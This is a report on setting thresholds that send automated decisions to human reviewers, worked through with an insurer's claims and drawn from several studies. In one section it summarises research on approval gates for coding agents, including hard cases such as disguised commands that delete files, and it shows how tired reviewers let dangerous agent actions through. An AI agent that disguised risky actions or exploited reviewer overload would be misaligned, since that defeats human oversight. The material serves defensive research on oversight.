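The order of the tests matters because a very strict threshold may leave too few claims to test. If only 30 checked claims fall below it, even zero errors would support only an upper limit of 9.5% on the error rate. The first test then fails and the procedure stops, even though a looser threshold might have passed.

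Learn then Test, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, puts these repairs into a general procedure:

1. List the candidate thresholds.
2. For each one, assume that its true error rate is at the limit, and calculate the probability of seeing as few errors as the sample contains.
3. Reject the thresholds for which that probability is too high, after dividing the 5% or testing in a fixed order.
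4. Choose the remaining threshold with the highest coverage.

If the true error rate were 5%, the insurer's 500 claims with a p of 0.02 would produce ten or fewer errors less than 0.1% of the time, so that threshold passes easily. The method doesn't need the error rate to rise steadily with coverage, so it suits uneven curves like the one above.

### What conformal guarantees cover

Conformal methods also turn a sample of checked cases into a guarantee, but the usual version guarantees how often a set of possible answers will contain the right one. For each claim, the software gives "valid", "invalid" or both. The method uses the checked claims to decide how wide these sets must be to contain the right answer for, say, at least 95% of new claims on average. The guarantee holds even with a poor model, which will answer "both" more often.

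The insurer could pay when the only answer is "valid" and send the other claims to a person. But the 95% guarantee covers all claims, including those where the answer is "both", which cannot be wrong. If half of 1,000 claims get both answers, the 50 errors that the guarantee allows could all be among the other 500, so 10% of the single answers could be wrong. An organisation with a limit on automatic errors has to test those errors directly, which Learn then Test can do.

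Like a pooled reliability table, the guarantee can hide poor results for one group. If 200 of 1,000 claims are for old houses, the sets could contain the right answer for only 83% of those claims and 98% of the rest, and still reach 95% overall. Learn then Test has the same weakness if the insurer tests only the overall rate. Testing each group separately fixes this, but showing an error rate under 1% in each of five groups would take at least 1,495 checked decisions.

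Neither method gives the probability that a particular decision is right. A customer whose aquarium flooded her living room might have the only claim of its kind that year, and a low error rate on burst pipes is little evidence that the decision on her claim is right. If a guarantee holds only on average over possible samples, an unlucky sample can also produce a threshold that does worse than promised for as long as the insurer uses it. Once the claims change, the old sample no longer supports any of these guarantees.

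### When more labels mean less review

A cautious bound usually sends more cases for review, but collecting more labels can offset some of that increase. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with two AI models. JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, judged which of two responses was better. If its confidence fell below a threshold, the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra judged the pair instead.

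The limit therefore allowed the combined system to be at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the threshold. The first used the most permissive threshold whose measured loss of accuracy was within two points. The second also required a pessimistic estimate of the loss, its 95% confidence bound, to be within two points.

Each of 2,000 simulated trials split 1,850 labelled pairs at random, using one part to choose a threshold and the rest to test it.

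| Labels used | Measured loss: trials over the limit | Measured loss: median escalated | Confidence bound: trials over the limit | Confidence bound: median escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 39.7% | 6% | 6.6% | 32% |
| 96 | 44.0% | 6% | 5.2% | 32% |
| 192 | 48.5% | 6% | 4.8% | 21% |
| 384 | 50.0% | 5% | 2.9% | 13% |

With the confidence bound, increasing the number of labels from 96 to 384 reduced both the share of cases escalated and the chance of exceeding the limit. More labels narrowed the margin for uncertainty, so the rule could safely accept more of JEV's answers.

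More labels did not help the rule based on measured loss. The rule picks the least strict threshold whose measured loss is within the limit. That measured loss tends to be right at the limit, and in about half of such cases the true loss is over it. An organisation that reports only the observed error rate of its chosen threshold has the same problem.

The pairs came from two benchmarks, the easier RewardBench and the harder JudgeBench. Choosing a separate threshold for each, again with the confidence bound, cut the chance of breaking the overall limit to 0.6% with 96 labels. With a shared threshold, the overall score could hide a serious failure on one benchmark. In another test with a different expensive model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the system gained 0.8 points on RewardBench and lost 4.8 on JudgeBench, but its overall loss was only 0.1 points.

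Li and colleagues then tried the confidence bound on two new sets of tasks, with 100 labels each. On 570 further pairs, the system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% while escalating 74% of them. JEV alone was 76.1% accurate. A looser threshold would have escalated 60% and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, which was still within the limit, so the bound escalated more pairs than it needed to.

The bound can be too low because it is calculated from the spread of the losses in the sample. At both thresholds chosen for the new tasks, the system had matched GPT-6's result on all 100 pairs, so the formula gives a bound of exactly zero. By the exact method, no losses in 100 pairs is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 3%, more than the two points allowed, although gains on other pairs could offset some of that. Ruling out a loss rate of 2% would take 149 pairs without a loss. The main simulation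 also reused a single pool of pairs, so it doesn't show how the thresholds would perform on different data.

An insurer can use the same method with its reviewers in place of GPT-6. But the limit applied to errors as judged against GPT-6's answers, and reviewers' decisions are a suitable standard only if someone has checked how accurate they are.

### Rare errors and the rate to limit

A limit on overall errors can be worthless when bad cases are rare. If 2% of claims contain a forged invoice, a detector that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. It meets a 5% limit on errors with no reviewers but catches no forgeries.

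Rafe and Das (2026) faced this problem with police crash reports in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*. Texas police write about 558,000 usable crash descriptions a year. Rafe and Das had JEV read a sample and answer questions such as whether a driver was using a phone. For nine of the questions, the official crash record has a field to compare with JEV's answer.

On 150,000 randomly chosen descriptions, the model's overall error rate against that record was between 0.3% and 2.1%, so a 5% limit would require no human review for any of the nine. Yet only 21% of its flags for unbelted occupants agreed with the record, and the highest agreement, for crashes involving animals, was 85%. On seat belts, a program that always answered "no" would have made fewer errors than the model (1.7% compared with 2.0%).

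Rafe and Das therefore required at least 90% of the flags that nobody reviews to be right, with a person reviewing the rest. To meet this target, judged against the official record, Texas would need 68,049 review decisions a year across the nine questions. Some descriptions would need review for more than one question, so reviewers would read 61,994 descriptions, or 11.1% of the year's total. For eight of the nine questions, they would have to review essentially every flag.

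Much of this review work comes from gaps in the official record. Trained coders labeled 400 descriptions, which gave 2,416 usable judgments. When the model flagged something that the record left out, the coders agreed with the model 59% of the time. If the coders' labels replace the record as the standard, the share of flags needing review ranges from none for several questions to 72% for driving the wrong way. Applying those shares to all the flags in a year gives roughly 9,800 decisions, about a seventh of the original workload. The estimate is uncertain because some questions had very few positive examples, such as drug use, which had eight.

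The researchers chose each threshold using half of the descriptions and tested it on the other half. In the test half, 90.6% of the accepted flags across all 16 yes-or-no questions were correct, which met the 90% target. But the lower confidence bound was 84.4%, so the true rate could be below 90%.

A limit on wrong flags does not limit missed cases. On vehicle defects, 96% of the model's flags agreed with the coders, so it needed no review under the 90% rule, but it missed 46% of the defects. That may be acceptable for an agency that wants a reliable list of examples, but it would be bad for a hospital looking for a disease.

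Which error rate to limit therefore depends on what the software does automatically. If it acts on the cases it flags, the organisation should limit the share of flags that are wrong. If it lets unflagged cases through, as the insurer's forged-invoice check does, the organisation should limit the miss rate.

Measuring a miss rate takes a lot of reviewer time because the insurer first has to find enough bad cases. To support a statement that the check misses under 5% of forgeries, the insurer would need to test it on 59 forged invoices, and the check would have to catch them all. If 2% of claims are forged, finding 59 takes about 2,950 random investigations, or 393 hours of reviewer time. Planting forgeries would take less time, but they would probably be easier to spot, like other planted errors.

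### When no threshold qualifies

Sometimes no threshold keeps errors under the limit. Lonkar, writing about software that reads invoices and bank statements, proposes that in this case the system may not process documents automatically, and that nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The paper is theoretical and tests no system, but the rule would stop people from moving the limit whenever the software exceeds it.

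Lonkar also wants separate limits for critical facts such as amounts, plus and minus signs, currencies and account numbers, so that a good average can't make up for a failure on any of them. An invoice reader that sometimes turns 1,250 euros into 12,500 would fail even if it got every address right.

If the insurer set a limit of 1%, its software would not qualify, because its error rate is 2% even on the safest group of claims it can identify. All 10,000 claims would then go to people. But reviewers who are right 95% of the time would make more mistakes on that group than the software, so the limit would make those decisions worse. Lonkar counts reviewers' errors when comparing the costs of different thresholds, but not when deciding whether the software qualifies. An organisation should measure its reviewers' error rate before it chooses a limit, or it may rule out the more accurate option.

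The insurer also fails Lonkar's condition on review capacity. With a 5% limit, it can pay at most 7,142 claims automatically, which leaves 2,858 for staff to review, but they have time for only 1,800.

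## Fitting the threshold to the time reviewers have

Each month, the cost calculation selects the insurer's 2,000 claims with a p above 0.217 for review. Reviewing them takes 267 hours, but the staff have 240, which is enough for 1,800 claims. The insurer therefore has to choose 200 claims to pay without a review.

### Ranking claims by what a review saves

If the insurer would otherwise pay a claim, paying costs 500p on average. A review by its 95% accurate reviewers costs 125 − 75p, including their mistakes. The expected saving from a review is the difference:

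500p − (125 − 75p) = 575p − 125

The saving is zero when p is 0.217 and grows by 5.75 euros with each percentage point of p. The corrected scores give all 2,000 claims the same p of 0.50, so they can't be used to rank the claims. Suppose a better model spreads the claims over five values of p with the same average.

| p | Claims | Saving per review (euros) | Claims reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 400 | 277.50 | 400 |
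| 0.60 | 400 | 220.00 | 400 |
| 0.50 | 400 | 162.50 | 400 |
| 0.40 | 400 | 105.00 | 400 |
| 0.30 | 400 | 47.50 | 200 |

The reviewers work from the top down and run out of time halfway through the last group. Paying the remaining 200 claims without review loses 9,500 euros a month in savings, compared with 32,500 euros if the 200 unreviewed claims were chosen at random.

The value of extra reviewer time depends on the claims that just missed review. In one more hour, a reviewer could handle 7.5 more claims with a p of 0.30 and save 356 euros after subtracting the usual cost of the reviews. The insurer could pay up to 356 euros an hour above that cost for overtime and still gain. This holds for only 27 more hours, because the next claims in line have a p of 0.12, and reviewing one of them loses 56 euros.

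Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its shadow price. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a shadow price in a system that the online retailer Wayfair built to check product images. The system can use a more expensive reasoning model, and if it overspends during training, the shadow price rises and fewer images qualify for that model.

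Ranking by p alone works only if all claims are for similar amounts and take equally long to review. Reviewing a 60-euro invoice with a p of 0.70 loses 15 euros on average, while reviewing a 5,000-euro flood claim with a p of 0.10 saves 360. If the flood claim takes 40 minutes to review instead of 8, and the review costs five times as much, the saving falls to 260 euros, or 6.50 per minute. This is slightly more than for the claims with a p of 0.30 (5.94 per minute) and about half as much as for those with a p of 0.40 (13.13). When review time is short, the insurer should rank claims by the saving per minute.

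### Cases that cannot go without a review

The insurer can pay the 200 claims automatically because neither the law nor its own policy requires a person to approve payments. Automatic decisions are illegal where the law requires a person to decide. For example, a Californian health insurer whose doctors have fallen behind cannot let software deny the remaining requests for treatment, however high the scores. It can approve them or hire more doctors. Leaving them in a queue is risky because the law also covers delay.

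Sometimes the organisation has to automate less. If a face recognition system under the EU AI Act's two-person rule produces 80 matches a day and staff can confirm only 50, the operator must hire more staff or run the system in fewer places.

An agreed limit on errors can have the same effect. Paying 200 more claims at 0.30 raises the share of automatic payments that are wrong from 5.75% to 6.3%. If a contract sets the limit at 5%, the insurer cannot solve its staffing problem by raising the threshold. It needs either a better model or 381 hours for the 2,858 reviews the limit requires.

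Mandatory reviews also use up time before any ranking begins. If the law required the insurer to review 300 particular claims a month, those reviews would take 40 hours. The remaining 200 hours would be enough for 1,500 more.

### Why reviewers need spare time

Reviewing 1,800 claims a month would take all 240 hours, which works only if claims arrive at a steady pace and each takes exactly 8 minutes. In practice, reviewers sometimes have no claims to review on a quiet morning, and they can't save that time for a busy afternoon. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) sets reviewers' limits for each batch of cases, such as a day's work, because balancing the work over a month does not balance it each day.

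A standard formula from queueing theory shows how fast delays grow. Suppose the insurer has a single desk, open 240 hours a month with one reviewer at a time. Claims arrive at random, and the time each review takes varies widely around an average of 8 minutes. If u is the share of the reviewer's time in use, then:

average wait = 8 minutes × u / (1 − u)

| Reviews a month | Time in use | Average wait before the review starts |
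|---|---|---|
| 1,440 | 80% | 32 minutes |
| 1,620 | 90% | 72 minutes |
| 1,710 | 95% | 2.5 hours |
| 1,782 | 99% | 13.2 hours |

These hours count only time when the desk is open. At 1,800 reviews, the queue keeps getting longer. Two desks sharing one queue would have shorter waits, but the waits would still rise steeply as the desks neared full use.

Increasing the number of reviews from 1,710 to 1,782 saves about 3,400 euros a month but makes the average customer wait five times as long. An insurer might accept the longer wait on claims for kitchen floors, but a hospital reviewing possible strokes could not.

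The formula leaves out bursts, which lengthen delays. If a storm brings 300 extra claims for review, they add 40 hours of work. A desk that is 95% busy has 12 spare hours a month and needs more than three months to catch up. A desk that is 80% busy has 48 spare hours a month and catches up in 25 days.

Some customers can't wait, such as a family with no running water. The simplest answer is to put their claims at the front of the queue. If 180 of the 1,710 claims are urgent, those wait about 8 minutes on average, and the average wait for the rest rises from 152 minutes to 169. This works as long as staff mark only a small share of claims as urgent.

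The insurer can also keep a reviewer on call, which costs money on quiet days, or pay for the emergency repair at once and leave the rest of the claim for later. A fourth choice is to raise the threshold while the queue is long. This clears the backlog quickly, but someone with a fake invoice could wait for a storm before sending it. Raising the threshold also isn't an option for decisions the law reserves for a person. Where a wrong automatic decision in either direction could injure someone, as in a hospital, the only safe choices are priority and more staff.

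### A threshold does not fix the workload

A threshold that fits the budget on past cases may not fit it on new ones. Lyu and colleagues tuned their thresholds so that people would review under 20% of the product images in one sample. On 1,405 new images, the system sent 21.7% to people. The same overshoot at the insurer would add 170 claims a month, or 23 hours of work.

The insurer could instead rank each day's claims and review a fixed number from the top. This keeps the workload constant, but the risk the insurer accepts varies from day to day. If a wave of fake invoices arrives on Tuesday, the insurer will pay some claims that it would have reviewed on Monday. A sensible compromise is to review a fixed number but call in extra staff when claims above some higher p would otherwise go unreviewed.

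The Wayfair results also show that a small amount of human review can raise accuracy substantially. Without review, Lyu and colleagues' system was right on 69.5% of the images. Sending 21.7% of them to people raised this to 82.8%, while sending the same number at random would have raised it to about 76%. The escalated images were harder than average, as the cheaper of the system's two models was right on only 39.7% of them, compared with 68.0% of all images. However, Lyu and colleagues counted every reviewed image as correct. If reviewers were right 90% of the time, accuracy would be about 80.6%.

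### Two thresholds under one budget

Unlike the insurer's software, which never refuses a claim, software that can both approve and refuse needs two thresholds, with people reviewing the cases in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows how to set both thresholds when people can review only a fixed number of cases.

Suppose the goal is to make as many correct decisions as possible, the scores are calibrated and reviewers never make mistakes. Without a review, the software picks the likelier answer and is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), where p is the score. A review removes that risk. It therefore helps most at 0.5, where the software is as likely to be wrong as right, and helps as much at 0.4 as at 0.6. The best policy is to start at 0.5 and widen the review zone evenly on both sides until the reviewers'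 time is used up.

The best review zone moves away from 0.5 when one error costs more than the other. If the insurer allowed automatic refusals, the most valuable reviews would be those at 0.8. If reviewers were 95% accurate and had time only for reviews that save at least 200 euros, the zone would run from 0.565 to 0.870.

It also moves when the organisation judges the system by its F1 score, which ignores correct negative decisions and so suits searches for something rare. With calibrated scores, the cutoff that gives the best F1 is half that F1. If the best F1 is 0.80, the cutoff is 0.40, so the most useful reviews are no longer centred on 0.5. The zone may also extend further on one side of the cutoff than on the other.

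Muric and Minton tried 900 pairs of thresholds on simulated sets of 10,000 cases. When high and low scores were equally common, the best F1 from reviewing 20% of cases was about 0.93, and further reviews added less and less. Reaching a high F1 took more review when most scores were low than when most were high. This is probably because a set of mostly low scores contains fewer positive cases, so the same number of mistakes lowers F1 by more. The paper attributes the difference to lower confidence, but the two sets of scores were mirror images, so the model's confidence was the same in both.

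They also applied the method to their company's software for matching records, and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with under 3% of cases reviewed. They had no correct answers to compare with, so they calculated the F1 from the model's own scores, assuming these were calibrated. An overconfident model would look just as good. An insurer should draw such a curve from claims that people have checked.

### Matching cases to reviewers

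A threshold on p treats all reviewers alike. Learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates how likely the model and a person each are to be right about a case, then gives the case to whichever is more likely to be right. If the model is 80% likely to be right about a claim, and reviewers get that kind of claim right only 70% of the time, the model should decide it. The estimates can differ for each reviewer, since a former plumber may be good at judging pipes but poor at judging roofs.

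When reviewers' time is limited, the insurer can't send every claim to its best reviewer, so it has to consider its claims together. Suppose one reviewer is right 99% of the time and another 90%, and each has time for one more claim.

| Claim | Saving with the 99% reviewer | Saving with the 90% reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| p of 0.30 | 109.50 euros | −30.00 euros |
| p of 0.70 | 315.50 euros | 230.00 euros |

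Giving the less suspicious claim to the better reviewer saves 339.50 euros in total, compared with 285.50 for the opposite assignment. The claim with the lower p is more likely to be valid, and wrongly refusing a valid claim is the expensive mistake, so the better reviewer's accuracy matters most on that claim.

Alves and colleagues built a system that makes such assignments for whole teams. They call it DeCCaF, for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework". It works in four steps:

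1. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. Train a second model on past human decisions to estimate the probability that a given analyst will decide a given case correctly. Each past case needs a decision from only one analyst.
3. In both steps, give more weight to cases where a mistake would be expensive.
4. For each batch, search for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions, while keeping each analyst within a set number of cases.

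In symbols, the last step maximises

Σᵢ Σₐ P(correct | case i, decider a) × Aᵢₐ

where Aᵢₐ is 1 if case i goes to decider a and 0 otherwise. Each case goes to exactly one decider, which can be the classifier. Finding the perfect assignment can take very long, but the researchers saw no significant improvement after 60 seconds of searching.

The second step is the practical advance, because earlier methods for teams required every analyst to have judged every training case. The researchers also train the classifier on all cases, not just the ones it will probably keep, because otherwise it would do badly on those it had to take over when an analyst was away.

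The test of DeCCaF used an artificial dataset of bank account applications, based on real ones, in which 1.1% of applications were fraudulent. A separate model raised alerts, and DeCCaF divided these between the classifier and nine simulated analysts, whose chance of error depended on the details of each application. The six scenarios combined two alert rates with three ratios between the costs of the two types of error.

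If a missed fraud counts as one unit, errors in one scenario with the main cost ratio cost 3.40 units per 100 alerts with DeCCaF, 3.63 with an older method that trains a separate model for each analyst, 4.0 with random assignment, and 4.58 when every alert was left to the classifier. Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4% across the scenarios, which roughly matches their figures for DeCCaF against the older method. DeCCaF was significantly better than that method in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, it could not be distinguished from random assignment.

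The gain is useful but modest, and real analysts might behave less predictably than simulated ones. In the two scenarios where wrongly rejecting a customer was penalized least, the model of the analysts could not rank their decisions by how likely each was to be right. The test also gave the classifier and each analyst about a tenth of the alerts, so it shows who should take each alert but not how many alerts people should see.

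Such a system can also make a good reviewer look bad. If the software sends the hardest claims to the best reviewer, her error rate rises while her colleagues' rates fall, and a manager who reads only the totals may misjudge them. The researchers suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen claims. The insurer could use these to compare its reviewers fairly and to update its estimates of each person's accuracy.

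### If reviewers get worse as they work

The calculations above assume that a reviewer's last case of the day gets the same attention as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption for coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. A common precaution is to make an agent wait for a person's approval before it takes a risky action.

Turan collected 125 such actions, most of them chosen to be hard, like installing an unfamiliar package or running a disguised command to delete files. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Fixed rules then scored the risk of the clear cases from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones on the same scale. Actions at or above a threshold went to a reviewer.

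It was often unclear which actions should count as risky. Turan had a language model label all 125 actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Since all three were simulated, this score doesn't show how much people would agree. The insurer has less of this problem with invoices, because a phone call can settle whether an invoice is genuine, but it would have the same problem with a phrase like "reasonable care".

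Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires. After n reviews, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. With a C of 25, the reviewer's accuracy is 100% for the first 25 actions, then falls by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20%. The simulation varied the escalation rate and counted the dangerous actions that got through because nobody reviewed them or the reviewer missed them.

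| C | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, escalating every action let more dangerous actions through than escalating about two thirds of them. But Turan assumed the fatigue and simulated its effects without human reviewers, and nobody has fitted the formula to real ones. The assumed curve falls so steeply that the best escalation rate was very likely to be below 100%, as Turan acknowledges, so 64% should not be treated as a target. Even the best settings let through between 22% and 56% of the dangerous actions, partly because the risk scores were poor on these hard examples.

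An insurer could measure its reviewers' accuracy at different points in a shift and use the results instead of the assumed curve. If accuracy fell from 95% to 90% in the last two hours, the cost-based threshold for those hours would rise from 0.217 to 0.346. Shortening shifts would probably be better than raising the threshold. Reviewing the claims with the largest savings first would also help, because mistakes caused by tiredness would then affect claims where a review matters less.

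### One reader or two

A score can also save reviewers' time when a person still reviews every case. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 7 (low risk) or 8 to 9 (intermediate risk), and two read those scoring 10 (high risk). The software also marked suspicious areas on images in the intermediate and high groups. If it failed to produce a score, the examination got the standard two readings.

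Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with the earlier figures on workload and detection.

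| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The workload fell by 44.2%. The Engineer reports that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, so the saving would be about 970 hours. Radiologists also found 29% more cancers with almost no extra false positives.

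An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. The trial tested whether the new method would raise this rate by more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed. ecancer's news report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) went further and stated that the method reduces later diagnoses by 12%. But the difference was 82 cases against 93 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), although sensitivity rises with every extra cancer found at screening, including any that would never have caused harm.

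At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial, so it does not show that screening can do without radiologists, and Gommers told ecancer that the results don't support replacing them. The single readers of low-scoring mammograms had the software's scores, and sometimes its marks, to help them. The trial can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of dropping a reader, so it does not show that a second reader adds nothing on these mammograms. It also tested only one cutoff, in one country, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

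Radiologists seem to contribute by limiting how many women are recalled. The software flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%. Recalling every flagged woman would have meant about 400 more recalls.

A different Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test removing readers. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse at detection. A case for removing readers should rest on trials like this one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started to use AI-supported screening.

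The insurer could also use its score to decide which refusals need a second reviewer. When one of its 95% accurate reviewers refuses a claim with a p of 0.30, the refusal is wrong about 11% of the time. If a second, equally accurate reviewer makes mistakes independently of the first, a second look would save about 160 euros on average, over three times the 47.50 euros gained from a first review of another claim at 0.30. At a p of 0.70, only about 2% of refusals are wrong, and a second look costs more than it saves. The insurer should therefore spend some of its 240 hours checking refusals of claims with a low p, even though it will then pay a few more claims without any review.

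## Whether reviewers catch the errors sent to them

The insurer set its thresholds assuming that its reviewers are right 95% of the time, but it has never tested this. If they were right only 80% of the time, the review zone would start at 0.531 instead of 0.217, so even a claim with a p of 0.50 would be cheaper to pay than to review.

Reviewers can fail for at least five reasons:

| Cause | What happens to the claim | What might help |
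|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The clerk sees a fairly low p and accepts an invoice whose total someone has altered | Showing the invoice before the score |
| Lack of time | She has 90 seconds and never opens the photographs | Fewer cases per day |
| Missing information | The file doesn't say whether the old pipe was corroded | Permission and time to phone the plumber |
| Lack of authority | She thinks the claim is valid but can't pay it without a supervisor | The power to decide |
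| Her own error or prejudice | She misreads an exclusion, or distrusts customers who write in a second language | Training, and a second reader |

All five appear in the insurer's files as a wrong decision with a clerk's name on it, but they need different remedies. For example, teaching a clerk to question the software won't help if the missing fact is at the plumber's office.

### Following a wrong suggestion

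*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in medical imaging. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

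| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped the radiologists, but not enough. Part of the gap arises because correct suggestions helped them, so the table doesn't show how much worse they did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that no patient's care depended on the readings and that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The lower error rate is less reassuring for an insurer, because a review threshold is meant to select the cases the software is most likely to get wrong.

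A smaller study did compare the same readers with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, and the AI marked some harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

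People can also rely on software to tell them where to look. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. An insurer's clerk might skip the labour charge on an invoice because the software has highlighted only the charge for parts.

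Warnings and training may not be enough to stop reviewers from following wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even when they knew the system was unreliable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. One group received language model advice that contained serious errors in three of six cases, and it reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

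In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also distrust software that is right. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. First, 528 members of the public did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if the person they chose did well.

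The researchers randomly assigned each professional to one of three groups. The first had no AI. The second had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The third had a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of AI they had.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but on average they earned no more with an AI than without one.

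Yet the advice influenced whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. That bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic one. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Advice that shifts every choice slightly in the same direction can produce a discriminatory pattern even if people ignore most of it.

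Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. The task was artificial and the payments averaged only a few euros, so the study doesn't show how large these effects would be in a real bank. It does show that fair software is not enough if nobody checks the final decisions. The insurer should compare refusal rates for valid claims across groups before and after the reviewers decide.

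### When people and AI did better together

Some of the best evidence for human review with AI comes from medical screening. Besides the Swedish breast-screening trial, Sánchez describes two trials of software that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they didn't. In the other, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

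The results were less encouraging when doctors had to work out a diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either the usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so having a physician in charge made the result much worse than the model's own, at least on these written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of GPT-4 on patient care tasks found a modest improvement.

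Sánchez suggests that the difference depends on how hard the advice is to check. A doctor can check a mark on a video by looking at that spot, but checking a diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. This is plausible, though none of the trials tested it. If Sánchez is right, clerks should get more help from software that marks two different fonts on an invoice than from software that labels the claim suspicious.

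The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who combined the results of about 100 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. This fits the Columbia River study's condition that reviewers must outperform the model on the cases it escalates.

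An average gain can also hide a loss on hard cases. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions a study of pathologists whose overall results improved with AI, although it led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. An insurer that tests its reviewers on a mix of ordinary claims could miss this.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green doubts that people can provide the oversight that policies require, so he argues that these policies give agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems but don't make those systems safe. In his view, when a system causes harm, the blame then falls on the reviewer, who had little control over it, instead of on the people who built it or chose to use it.

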